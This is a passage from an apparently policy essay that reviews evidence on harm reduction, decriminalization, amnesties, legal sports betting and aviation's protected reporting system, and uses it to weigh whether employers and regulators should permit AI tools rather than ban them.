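The overdose result is less secure than the HIV result, which agrees with the older reviews. McKenna disputes the overdose result in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*. Fentanyl is an obvious concern because it was already spreading through New England in the second half of 2014, according to records of seized drugs analyzed in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024). If a county opened an exchange because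 its drug problem was getting worse, the comparison could count deaths caused by a stronger drug supply as effects of the exchange. The 1995 review doesn't have this problem, but it can't show how exchanges affect overdoses now that fentanyl is common.

### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone administers it in time. By making opioid use less deadly, it could also encourage more use. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* by comparing US states that widened access at different times. Wider access led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and more theft, with no measurable net fall in opioid deaths. They explain that each use became less risky, but the number of uses grew enough to cancel the benefit (quoted in Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It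 Hard*). They call this moral hazard, though it is closer to risk compensation, since users are responding to a lower danger to themselves.

Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, criticized the study's measure of access in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), arguing that passing a law does not immediately put naloxone in everyone's hands. If few people got the drug, a flat death rate is weak evidence of what happens when people do get it. Zoorob and colleagues add that the study did not account for the spread of fentanyl, which could have hidden a benefit. The rise in emergency visits is also ambiguous, because some of the additional patients might otherwise have died or avoided the hospital.

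Studies of actual distribution are more favorable to naloxone. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* reviews a Massachusetts study that compared communities by how many people they had trained to respond to overdoses. Opioid death rates were 27 percent lower in communities that had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents than in communities with no program, and 46 percent lower in those that had trained more. The researchers adjusted for demographics and drug use, but communities that organize a large program may differ in other ways too. In Chicago, overdose deaths more than doubled in the four years before a program began, then fell 30 percent in the three years after. Without a comparison city, it's hard to know how much of that fall the program caused.

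All of these studies infer risk-taking from deaths and hospital visits, which also depend on the drug supply.

### How much people compensate

Outside drug policy, people usually respond to safety measures by taking more risks, which offsets some of the benefit but not all of it. The psychologist Robert MacCoun reviewed the research in 1998 and found that any increase in unsafe conduct was generally slight. For example, the Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that air bags cut traffic deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 percent, even though drivers seem to have become less careful. Later research refuted a 1975 study that had concluded that riskier driving more than canceled the benefit of safer cars.

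The average does not show the shift in who gets hurt. In the air bag study, deaths fell among people inside cars but rose among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside them. Drivers with air bags took more risk, and part of that risk fell on people who had no air bag.

Compensation also depends on whether people notice the safeguard. Leonard Evans, who studied traffic safety, found no measurable change in behavior when a safety measure was largely invisible to the driver, or when it affected only the severity of a crash, not its likelihood. Scottish pubs tried serving drinks in glasses that crumbled instead of shattering, which made fights less dangerous without giving anyone a reason to fight more. For AI agents, the equivalent would be automatic backups, or limits on what a program can access, that work without the user thinking about them. A prominent "safe mode", by contrast, might lead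 people to stop checking what the agent does.

### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have bought elsewhere while staff watch for overdoses. This comes close to conditional legalization, because visitors can do something drug laws normally forbid as long as someone is watching.

The best-known evaluation, by Marshall and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2011), compared overdose deaths before and after Vancouver opened North America's first legal supervised injection site in 2003. The death rate fell by 35 percent within 500 meters of the site and by 9 percent in the rest of the city. This is encouraging, but the area around the site was small, so the estimate depends on fairly few deaths, and the data end in 2005, before fentanyl became widespread. More recently, *County by county estimation of HIV, Hepatitis C Virus, and deaths averted* (Sportiello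 and Palli, 2026) projects the benefits of opening sites across the United States. Its results depend on assumptions about how well the sites work, so it can't replace a comparison of places with and without them.

Many people use the sites when they are available. British Columbia's sites recorded 81,416 visits in January 2026, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Decriminalization Data Report to Health Canada* (2026). Staff can respond to an overdose during any of those visits, but not when someone uses drugs alone at home. The figure does not show how many different people visited or how many drug users never come.

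Interviews suggest that people hide their drug use when they have fewer places to use openly. After British Columbia banned public use again in 2024, participants in a study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Impact of Recriminalization of Drug Possession in British Columbia, Canada* described an urgent need to "use and hide", which pushed them into alleyways, stairwells and tents, where help is less likely to arrive. Deaths in the province still fell over the same period, so if hiding caused deaths, other changes outweighed that effect.

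### Oregon's decriminalization

In November 2020, Oregon voters approved Measure 110, making Oregon the first US state to decriminalize possession of all drugs for personal use. The measure took effect in February 2021. The rate of fatal overdoses rose by about 50 percent that year, and in March 2024 the legislature voted to make possession a crime again starting that September.

Economists and health researchers disagreed about whether the measure increased deaths. Spencer estimated that it caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. Joshi and colleagues found no effect. Zoorob and colleagues argue that neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, which reached the West Coast years after the East Coast.

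The researchers measured fentanyl's spread by the share of drugs sent to laboratories by police that contained fentanyl or a related substance. In Oregon, this share rose most sharply in the first half of 2021, when Measure 110 took effect. The researchers used trends in other states from 2008 to 2022 to estimate what Oregon's death rate would have been without the measure. When they did not account for fentanyl's spread, Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected. When they did, it had 0.51 fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

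In their model, each additional percentage point in fentanyl's share goes with 0.16 more deaths per 100,000 people per half-year, so a rise of between 11 and 12 points would be enough to account for the entire 1.83.

The result does not prove that decriminalization was harmless, because the range of uncertainty runs from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years. But even the upper end is below the 182 deaths that Spencer attributed to the first year alone. Seizures are also an imperfect measure of what people take, and it is difficult to separate the effects of two events that happened in the same six months.

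Decriminalization might have attracted fentanyl to Oregon, in which case adjusting for fentanyl would hide part of the harm. This seems unlikely, because fentanyl also surged in all four neighboring states during the same period. *It wasn’t here, and now it is. It’s everywhere* reports that deaths involving illicit fentanyl had already risen 94 percent in the western United States between July 2019 and December 2020. Washington State provides another check. Its supreme court struck down the drug possession law in February 2021, and after the legislature made possession a misdemeanor in July, deaths rose faster than before.

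Measure 110 was also supposed to pay for treatment, housing and harm reduction services. Most of the money did not reach providers until after August 2022, so the studies mainly measure the effects of removing penalties without adding much help.

### British Columbia's decriminalization

British Columbia began a similar experiment on January 31, 2023, allowing adults to carry up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. The province restored the ban on possession in most public places in May 2024 and let the rest of the pilot expire in January 2026.

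A study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* compared British Columbia with the rest of Canada from August 2020 to March 2025. *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026) reports that police recorded 39 percent fewer possession incidents than expected from the earlier trend. The raw counts fell further, from about 625 a month to 188, but they were already falling before the decriminalization pilot. After the pilot was partly reversed, incidents rose by 68 percent.

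Overdose deaths showed no such effect. Compared with the earlier trend, they were 19 percent lower in British Columbia and 25 percent lower in Ontario, which had not changed its drug laws, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. Deaths in British Columbia have since fallen much further. The Canadian Press' *B.C. drug deaths hit lowest level since before pandemic* (2026) reported 109 deaths in May 2026, down about 55 percent from December 2023. This decline is weak evidence that ending the pilot reduced deaths, because it began in 2024, before the pilot ended, and deaths also fell across much of North America. A commentary published with the Canadian study lists other likely causes, including Chinese restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl and wider distribution of naloxone.

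The most important result for conditional legalization is that the pilot did not clearly bring more drug users into contact with services. One of its aims was to make people comfortable enough to seek help. But a national evaluation summarized by CIHR, Canada's health research funding agency, found no significant change in the number of people in opioid treatment. The Government of British Columbia reports that this number peaked in 2023 and then declined. The province also funded 24 outreach positions, whose staff made about 30,000 connections with people, but that figure measures the work of the new staff rather than the effect of the change in the law.

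British Columbia's policy gave people little reason to come forward. Police offered information about treatment if someone asked, and nobody had to register, attend an appointment or report anything. In the earlier table's terms, this was close to full permission for small amounts. Portugal, by contrast, sends people caught with drugs to a commission that can connect them with treatment, and they can avoid a fine by taking part voluntarily. In their commentary, Alexis Crabtree and Alissa Greer point out that British Columbia created no comparable way to connect people with care.

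Drug users may also have had less permission in practice than the policy gave them. Users in Vancouver reported more police seizures during the pilot's first year, according to Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026). People who still expect to lose their drugs have good reason to avoid officials.

The pilot offers some evidence about growth in drug use. *Stable patterns, shifting risks*, a study of drug users' behavior under decriminalization and after its partial reversal, describes patterns of use as stable. The study covered people who already used drugs, so it can't rule out that others started.

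British Columbia's government ended its drug decriminalization pilot amid complaints about public drug use, which no agency had systematically counted. Officials had also promised too much. Fischer, Jutras-Aswad and colleagues report in *Outcomes and implications of British Columbia's 'drug decriminalization initiative'* that supporters promoted it as a "tool to end the overdose crisis". An employer that lifts an AI ban could make the same mistakes by promising fewer data leaks without counting leaks beforehand, or by ignoring a side effect that staff care about more than leaks.

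### Prescribed opioids

In March 2020, British Columbia began allowing doctors and nurse practitioners to prescribe opioids to people at risk of overdose as an approved substitute for street drugs. The results depend on whom researchers study. Slaunwhite and colleagues found a lower risk of overdose and death among people who received the prescriptions than among similar people who didn't.

Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, compared the whole population of British Columbia with a weighted combination of six other provinces from 2016 to 2023. Opioid hospitalizations rose by 33 percent relative to the comparison group while only the safer supply prescription policy was in force, and by 58 percent once decriminalization was added. The study found no clear change in deaths, but its estimates are too imprecise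 to rule out a substantial rise or fall.

One explanation for the difference is that some recipients sold or traded their tablets. A prescription could cover up to 14 hydromorphone tablets a day, so even a few patients could supply many other people, including some who had never used opioids. The patients might then be safer even though the population as a whole was not. The same thing could happen if an AI company gave vetted researchers a model with fewer safeguards and some of them shared their accounts. A study that covered only the researchers would not detect harm done by the other people using those accounts.

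The hospital figures have other explanations too. The prescription policy began with the COVID-19 pandemic, which Nguyen and colleagues could adjust for only imperfectly. The additional rise under decriminalization may also mean that people felt safer asking for medical help, which was one of the policy's aims. It was no longer statistically significant when the comparison excluded Ontario and New Brunswick, which had small prescription programs of their own. I put more weight on the general lesson about diverted supply than on the 58 percent figure.

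### Low-tar cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes are the clearest case of a "safer" product that failed. Manufacturers reduced the tar that smoking machines measured, partly by adding tiny holes to the filter to mix air into the smoke. The machines took the same puff every time, but smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they puffed harder or more often, and some covered the holes with their fingers or lips. They took in much more tar than the machines had measured.

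Low-tar and filter cigarettes seemed like a reasonable alternative to quitting. According to the Institute of Medicine, they led more people to smoke and smokers to smoke more each day. Tobacco companies encouraged this with false claims about the health benefits. Even if each cigarette had been somewhat less harmful, the additional smoking could have canceled the gain.

Much of the harm therefore came from making the cigarettes seem legitimate, and this didn't depend on government approval, since the companies could sell them without it. A similar danger arises with AI when a safety test measures only the tool. A chatbot might make fewer errors on a fixed set of questions, but if people respond by giving it harder work and checking it less, the number of errors that reach customers may not fall.

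This history helps explain why the Institute of Medicine wants regulators to worry more about approving a harmful product as "safer" than about rejecting one that really is safer. If a harmful product attracts new users, many of them may become addicted, and withdrawing approval won't end their addiction. The harm may also be widespread before anyone can detect it, because tobacco can take decades to cause disease. The committee therefore recommends a higher standard of proof, small steps and close monitoring.

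Rejection can do permanent damage too. Some people caught HIV in the 1980s because officials refused to permit needle exchanges, and a later change of policy could not cure them. Methadone might also have failed the committee's test if regulators had demanded certainty at the start. It is an addictive opioid that doctors give to people addicted to heroin, and critics feared it would prolong addiction. Patients on methadone have had much lower death rates than untreated heroin users, although the evidence that it doesn't encourage new users is weaker.

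The asymmetry is strongest when permission is hard to withdraw and its effects are slow to appear. It gives a regulator good reason to be cautious about allowing the release of a powerful model's weights. It is much weaker for an employer trying an approved chatbot for three months, because the employer can measure the results and stop.

### Services and laws

Clean needles, naloxone and supervised consumption sites make drug use less dangerous. Decriminalization removes criminal penalties for using drugs, but it may change nothing else. In Oregon and British Columbia, selling drugs remained illegal after decriminalization, so buyers still depended on an uninspected supply. The case for permitting an unsafe practice is stronger when permission comes with a specific way to make the practice safer.

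The table shows which of the four conditions each piece of evidence tests. A death rate for a whole population reflects conditions 3 and 4 together, because it depends on both how dangerous each use is and how much use there is.

| Evidence | What changed | Conditions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packham | Syringe service | 3 and 4 | Less HIV, but more overdose deaths; the second finding is disputed |
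| Doleac and Mukherjee | Law widening access to naloxone | 3 and 4 | No net fall in deaths; disputed |
| Massachusetts naloxone study | Training and distribution | 3 and 4 | Lower death rates |
| Vancouver supervised site | Service with staff present | 3 | Fewer deaths nearby |
| Zoorob and colleagues | Possession law | 3 and 4 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| British Columbia pilot | Possession law | 2, 3 and 4 | Little sign of more treatment; no detectable effect on deaths |
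| Nguyen and colleagues | Prescriptions, then possession law | 3 and 4 | More hospitalizations; no clear effect on deaths |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Product | 3 and 4 | Little or no safety gain, and more smoking |

None of these studies directly tests condition 1, that much of the practice continues under a ban. The Government of British Columbia cites research suggesting that penalizing users does little to deter them. The Institute of Medicine warns that strict prohibition might still minimize total harm, because it keeps drugs expensive and hard to find. Both could be right, since punishing users and restricting sellers are different policies.

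### Limits of the comparison with AI

Much of the harm from drugs falls on the person who takes them, so someone who injects heroin has a strong reason to accept a clean needle. An employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot has less reason to accept a slower, safer tool, because the customers bear most of the risk. Voluntary services may therefore attract a smaller share of risky AI users than of drug users, and an overseer may have to rely more on requirements and audits. The victims of AI misuse are probably more like the pedestrians in the air bag study than like drug users.

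The cases also differ morally, because a government may reasonably tolerate a risk that adults mostly impose on themselves, but this is harder to justify when the risk falls on strangers. The distinction isn't absolute, since needle sharing also endangers sexual partners and addiction hurts families.

AI use has benefits that heroin use mostly lacks. If permitting a chatbot doubles the number of employees who use it, some of that added use is what the policy was meant to achieve. The total-harm formula leaves out these benefits, so a policy that fails the break-even test might still be worthwhile. But a person who gains from a risky practice may also be more willing to impose its risks on others.

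Some AI practices are easier to observe than drug use, since a company can log every request to its own chatbot. This advantage does not extend to open-weight models run on private computers.

AI changes at least as fast as the drug supply did. Fentanyl reached different states in different years, so researchers could separate its effects from the effects of changes in the law. A new AI model usually reaches everyone at once, which makes it even more important to compare organizations that lifted their bans with those that kept them.

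## Evidence from amnesties, legal betting and protected reporting

British Columbia gave drug users permission without asking for anything in return, and officials learned little about them. Other governments have set conditions. In 2018 Turkey legalized millions of illegal buildings whose owners paid a fee and submitted a form. US states now license bookmakers, who pay taxes and keep records of bets. American pilots can avoid punishment for many mistakes if they report them within ten days.

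### Turkey's building amnesty

By 2018, Turkey's rules against unauthorized building had failed. The urbanization ministry acknowledged that half the country's structures broke the regulations, according to Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*. Some buildings had no permit, while others had an extra floor or attic that wasn't in the plans. In May 2018, shortly before a general election, parliament passed an amnesty known as the "zoning peace".

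*Zoning Peace* (2018), a summary by the law firm Esin Attorney Partnership, gives the terms. The owner of a building built before December 31, 2017 could buy a registration certificate. The fee was a percentage of the sum of the land's taxable value and the building's approximate cost, set at 3 percent for homes and 5 percent for commercial property. The owner of a house that cost 200,000 lira, on land valued at 100,000, would pay 9,000. In return, the state canceled unpaid fines and demolition orders. The certificate remained valid until the property was rebuilt or the area was redeveloped.

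Owners described their own buildings, and no official inspected the structure before issuing a certificate. Aksoy Khurami (2024), in *Unconditional authorization*, calls the process "uncontrolled, self-declared, and paid". Owners remained responsible for earthquake safety, which was odd because the law's stated purpose was to prepare for disasters, according to a land registry circular, Tapu ve Kadastro Genel Müdürlüğü's *3194 Sayılı İmar Kanununun Geçici 16. Maddesi (İmar Barışı)* (2018).

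A register of illegal buildings could have helped with that by showing engineers where to look first. Requiring an inspection before registration would probably have put off the owners of the weakest buildings, who had the most to lose. But the government could have registered buildings first and inspected them later, suspending each demolition order and canceling it only once the owner had made repairs. By canceling the orders at once, it gave up its main means of getting owners to make repairs.

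By the end of 2018, about 9.7 million people had applied for certificates and the ministry had issued 1.8 million, according to figures that the opposition politician Nermin Yıldırım Kara cited in a parliamentary question. The ministry eventually issued about 3.1 million. It is unclear what happened to the other applications. Aksoy Khurami gives two different totals for the revenue, 17 billion and 25 billion lira. Aksoy Khurami also writes that nobody outside the government knows where the approved buildings are or whether they meet building standards. To estimate where illegal housing was concentrated, Aksoy Khurami had to map more than 700,000 calls to the ministry's support line.

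TMMOB, the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers, warned in *İmar Barışı Raporu* (November 2018) that illegal buildings had bypassed the usual technical checks and were a danger to the public as well as their owners.

### Amnestied buildings in the 2023 earthquakes

In February 2023, earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria, killing 53,537 people in Turkey, according to *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake* (Yildirim, 2024). More than 200,000 buildings collapsed or were heavily damaged. An Istanbul city official said that 294,165 buildings in the ten affected provinces had received amnesty certificates.

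These totals don't show how many of the certified buildings fell, so they can't establish that the amnesty caused much of the destruction. Researchers would need the addresses to compare certified buildings with legal ones of the same age in the same district. Even if the certified buildings collapsed more often, that might show only that illegal buildings are weak. Because the certified buildings were already standing in 2018, the amnesty made matters worse only if the authorities would otherwise have demolished or strengthened some of them, or if people built more because they expected forgiveness.

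Age and poor construction are a rival explanation for the collapses. Daily Sabah reported that Özhaseki, a minister in the government that granted the amnesty, said most of the collapsed buildings followed regulations from before 2000 and many were badly built. He had an obvious interest in blaming older rules, but old and badly built structures would have been vulnerable with or without a certificate.

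At least one building that collapsed had a documented amnesty. The Isias Hotel in Adıyaman collapsed and killed 72 people, including 24 children from Cyprus. Its owners had added an unauthorized floor of 410 square meters in 2016, and the floor received an amnesty certificate on October 11, 2018, according to an expert report described in Cyprus Mirror's *Adıyaman's İsias Hotel* (2023).

Experts disagree about whether that floor contributed to the collapse. A report from Gazi University said it had not, while a later one from Dokuz Eylül University said it had, according to Cyprus Mail's *Earthquake hotel would not have collapsed if built legally* (2024). The second report mainly blamed errors in design and construction, and concluded that the hotel would have survived if it had met the 1998 building regulations. Other experts found river sand and gravel in the concrete. Whichever report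 is right about the floor, an engineer could have discovered how weak the concrete was by testing it in 2018. The strongest criticism of the amnesty is therefore that nobody checked a dangerous building after the amnesty had brought its owner to the authorities.

AI regulators could repeat this mistake with a register of fine-tuned models. If developers pay a fee and describe their own models but nobody tests them, the regulator will have a long list of models without knowing which ones are dangerous.

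### Whether amnesties encourage more violations

Turkish builders had good reason to expect an amnesty. Aksoy Khurami counts 14 amnesty laws since 1948. *Türkiye'de Depremin 25 Yılı*, a report by the Istanbul Planning Agency, counts eight since the 1999 earthquakes, and Yildirim counts more than ten since 2001. The totals probably differ because some amnesties were clauses in broader laws. In 2004 the government declared unauthorized building a crime and promised no more tolerance, but the 2018 amnesty forgave buildings put up in between.

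Aksoy Khurami cites earlier research in which the hope of legalization led to more unauthorized building and fewer construction permits around elections, as the theory of repeated amnesties predicts. That research doesn't isolate the effect of amnesties, because rapid migration to the cities and a shortage of affordable homes also gave people reasons to build illegally.

A study of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon comes closer to measuring moral hazard. Brazil revised its Forest Code in 2012 and excused some landowners from the consequences of earlier illegal clearing. In *Bailing out environmental liabilities*, Sant'Anna and Costa asked how this affected landowners who had obeyed the old law. These owners might conclude that obeying the law had no benefit and start clearing forest in the hope of a future amnesty. Sant'Anna and Costa compared the change in forest loss on these owners'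 land with the change on the land of owners who had broken the old law.

Among the law-abiding owners, the rate of forest loss was 0.457 percentage points higher than it would have been without the revision. The extra loss came to nearly 1 million hectares between 2012 and 2017, and the carbon emissions alone cost $2.4 billion. The amnesty seems to have changed the behavior of people it didn't cover.

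The study infers the owners' motive from what they did. Law-abiding owners presumably had more forest left to clear, so they may have responded more strongly to other changes, such as a rise in the price of farmland. Former law-breakers may have cleared more forest too, expecting another amnesty, in which case the comparison understates the effect. Still, the study is much better evidence than a count of illegal buildings after an amnesty.

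The same thing could happen in a company that forgives employees who used a banned chatbot. Colleagues who followed the rule went without the chatbot for months and got nothing in return, so they might ignore the next rule.

Governments struggle to promise credibly that an amnesty will be the last. President Erdoğan praised the zoning amnesty in 2019, but in March 2023 he said the government could no longer consider such laws, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*. Italy held building amnesties in 1985, 1994 and 2003. Some applications from 1985 were still undecided forty years later, when legislators proposed reopening the application window, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Such a backlog weakens even an amnesty that requires officials to examine each case, because the buildings stay in use while they decide.

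### Legal sports betting in the United States

For 25 years, a federal law prevented most US states from legalizing sports betting, until the Supreme Court struck it down in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* on May 14, 2018. *Legalized Sports Wagering in America* (Holden, Edelman and Miller, 2023) describes how quickly legal betting then spread. Sports betting is now legal in 39 states and the District of Columbia.

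Betting companies often told states that legalization would shrink or even eliminate the illegal market, according to Public Gaming's *PAPSA No Panacea for Black Market Sports Betting in US* (2024). This is the simplest argument for conditional legalization, that people already bet with illegal bookmakers, so the state might as well license some bookmakers, tax them and monitor them.

Licensed bookmakers took nearly $150 billion in bets in 2024, according to Mack's *Sports Gambling in the Post-Murphy Landscape*. They kept more than $14.2 billion, so bettors lost about 9.5 cents of each dollar they wagered. State and local governments collected about $2.9 billion in taxes.

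Much of this money did not come from illegal bookmakers. The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, estimated that the illegal share of betting fell from 40 percent in 2022 to about 33 percent in a later twelve-month period, which left a larger share visible to regulators. But Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* reports that the amount bet illegally rose by nearly a third, or roughly $20 billion, to $84 billion. These figures imply that total betting grew from about $160 billion to $256 billion.

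The illegal market might have grown even faster without legalization, since online betting was becoming easier everywhere. Or advertising by legal companies might have drawn in people who later went to illegal sites. A national total isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. *Illegal Sports Betting Is Actually Increasing in the 18 States* (Above the Law, 2020) reports that, in a survey of 3,451 adults for the same association, use of illegal offshore bookmakers had risen by 3 percent in a year in states with legal betting. This seems to conflict with the promise that legalization would eliminate the illegal market, although a small change in a survey could be partly chance.

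Estimates of the illegal market also vary widely. Yield Sec, a firm that monitors online gambling, counted 228 million illegal bets on the 2024 Super Bowl and 122 million legal ones, according to Vixio's *Illegal Betting Market Thrives Within US Legal Market, Report Suggests*. That would make 65 percent of the bets illegal. Part of the difference from the casino association's estimate may arise because Yield Sec counted bets and the association counted dollars. Both also have reasons to want particular results, since casinos want the government to act against their illegal competitors and the Campaign for Fairer Gambling has commissioned Yield Sec's research. Nobody has a reliable count of illegal betting, so it is hard to know what share of all betting is under oversight.

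### What legal betting did to household finances

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) used household transaction records to compare states that legalized sports betting at different times. Betting rose sharply after legalization, and people paid for it by putting less money into savings and investments, not by cutting back on other gambling or consumption. Legalization mainly harmed households already short of money, which took on more credit card debt and overdrew their bank accounts more often.

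Transaction records probably miss many illegal bets, such as those paid in cash. A person who switched from an illegal bookmaker to a licensed app could therefore look like a new bettor. But switching wouldn't by itself explain why savings fell and overdrafts rose. At least some of the betting must have been new, or existing bettors must have lost more.

Credit records show a similar pattern. In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio studied a representative sample of about 7 million US consumers. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points in states that legalized any form of sports betting, and by about 12 points in states that added online betting to existing in-person betting. An earlier version of the study found that bankruptcy filings became 25 to 30 percent more likely in the years after states allowed online betting, according to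 UCLA Anderson Review.

The 12-point decline seems too large. A Federal Reserve study found that only about 3.1 percent of people take up active sports betting after legalization, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Credit problems jump after betting is legalized, Fed study finds*. If the whole decline came from those people, their scores would have had to fall by an average of nearly 390 points, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Either online betting reached many more people or something besides betting contributed to the measured decline. The 0.7-point decline would require a fall of only about 23 points per new bettor, which is more plausible. The study also found more missed debt payments across whole counties after legalization, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

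The difference between the two estimates suggests that convenience mattered more than the appearance of approval, although advertising for betting apps may have added to both. If people bet more mainly because legalization made betting respectable, much of the damage should have come when legal betting counters opened. Instead, most of it came when people could bet on their phones. An employer who permits an AI tool similarly chooses how convenient to make it, and staff will use an assistant built into every program far more than one they have to open on a separate page.

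Evidence on the most serious harms is less clear. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Betting*, the earlier version of the credit study, reports that a 2024 study by Taylor and colleagues found that legal online betting increased calls to problem gambling hotlines, but that its evidence about suicide was inconclusive. Calls may have risen because more people were in trouble, or because more of those in trouble knew the number and felt able to call.

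State oversight didn't prevent these harms because it mostly had other aims, such as ensuring that bookmakers paid winners and taxes. Someone can lose the rent money on a licensed app without either the bettor or the bookmaker breaking a rule. The detailed records left by legal betting helped researchers measure the damage but did not by themselves protect anyone.

### Protected reporting in aviation

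In 1975 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began inviting people to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. An airline crash the year before had revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing information about dangers, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. Within four months the FAA had arranged for NASA to collect the reports, because it expected people to be more open with an agency that couldn't punish them.

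Anyone can report to the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report describing the event, with a name and contact details on a strip at the top. NASA can use the strip to call the pilot with questions, then stamps it with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask who they are, and a federal regulation bars it from using the report to punish anyone.

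The FAA may still learn about the event in another way, perhaps from a controller. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But if the pilot produces the stamped strip, the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, provided that:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
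- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the point when the pilot should have known about it.

Each limit reduces moral hazard. A pilot can't avoid a penalty by planning to break a rule and report it afterward, because the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. A pilot who keeps making mistakes also loses protection, since a formal finding counts against them for five years even when it brings no penalty. Reports of crimes or accidents aren't confidential. NASA tells people not to send them, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

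These rules also give pilots a selfish reason to report. The pilots' association writes that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver. The waiver resembles Kaplow and Shavell's standing discount and works partly because the FAA might discover the violation anyway.

The number of reports can't show how dangerous flying is. If reports about a runway double, pilots may be making more mistakes there, or they may have heard that controllers are watching it closely. Pilots who don't realize they made a mistake can't report it. Because NASA removes names, nobody can use the files to check whether a particular pilot improved.

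Reports are much better at showing how mistakes happen than how often they happen. If several pilots explain that they confused two similar signs, the FAA has good reason to replace the signs, even without knowing how common the confusion is. NASA passes urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes its findings so other pilots can learn from them.

This mechanism is convincing, but it doesn't prove that the system has prevented accidents. The FAA's rules explain how reports should improve safety but don't estimate the effect. The system covered the whole country from the start, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. Better aircraft and training have also made flying safer since 1975, so the long-term decline in accidents doesn't show whether the system helped.

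### What each scheme asked for

The three schemes asked for very different things, and only aviation reporting asked for information that directly helps to prevent harm.

| | Turkish amnesty | Legal sports betting | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people received | Cancellation of fines and demolition orders | A legal way to bet | No fine or suspension for many accidental violations |
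| What the overseer asked for | A fee and the owner's description of the building | Taxes and records from bookmakers | A prompt account of what went wrong |
| Condition 1: the practice continued under the rule | Yes, on a huge scale | Partly, but legalization also brought much new betting | Yes, because rules can't stop all mistakes |
| Condition 2: it came into view | Millions of buildings did, but not their structural defects | Legal bets did, while a large illegal market remained | The causes of mistakes did, but not their frequency |
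| Condition 3: being in view made it safer | No sign that it did | No sign that it protected household finances | Plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect |
| Condition 4: growth did not cancel the gain | Doubtful, since repeated amnesties probably encouraged building | Failed, judging by household finances | Probably held, because the waiver excludes deliberate violations |

The Turkish government and the US states also made money from what they permitted. Turkey's revenue depended on how many owners bought certificates, and a state that taxes betting collects more when people lose more. Strict conditions would have reduced both revenues. The FAA earns nothing from reports, so it has no financial reason to accept useless ones. Like the betting states, an AI regulator that relied on license fees could end up depending on the growth of the practice it was supposed to make safer.

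Aviation's waiver would not cover most banned AI use, because people usually use banned tools deliberately. It also would not cover people who deliberately break an AI company's rules to test its safeguards. An employer who copied the aviation rules could protect someone who accidentally pasted a customer's records into an approved chatbot, but not someone who had secretly used a banned one every day for a year.

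To hear from the second person, the employer could forgive deliberate violations, but that might encourage more of them. It could instead permit the chatbot on clear terms and protect people who report mistakes. This is closer to how aviation works, since pilots are allowed to fly and need forgiveness only for mistakes they make while flying.

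## What happens to AI use under a ban

An employer gains little by permitting a chatbot if its ban already stops most people from using one. Many people use forbidden AI tools, but few researchers have measured how many others obey the rules. The best natural experiment is Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted less than a month. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys, and companies that sell security software or AI training paid for many of them.

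### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the block came suddenly and covered only one country, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere in Europe who still had access.

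Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point scale. The gap averaged 21 points over the week and faded within days. Some Italians also used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. About 9 percent more people than expected connected that week through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to recognize.

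These figures show that people tried to evade the block, but not how many succeeded. Searches may have faded because people had found a VPN that worked or because they had given up.

Programmers' output gives some indirect evidence. The 2023 study followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. But releases were already rare, occurring on about 2 percent of days, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

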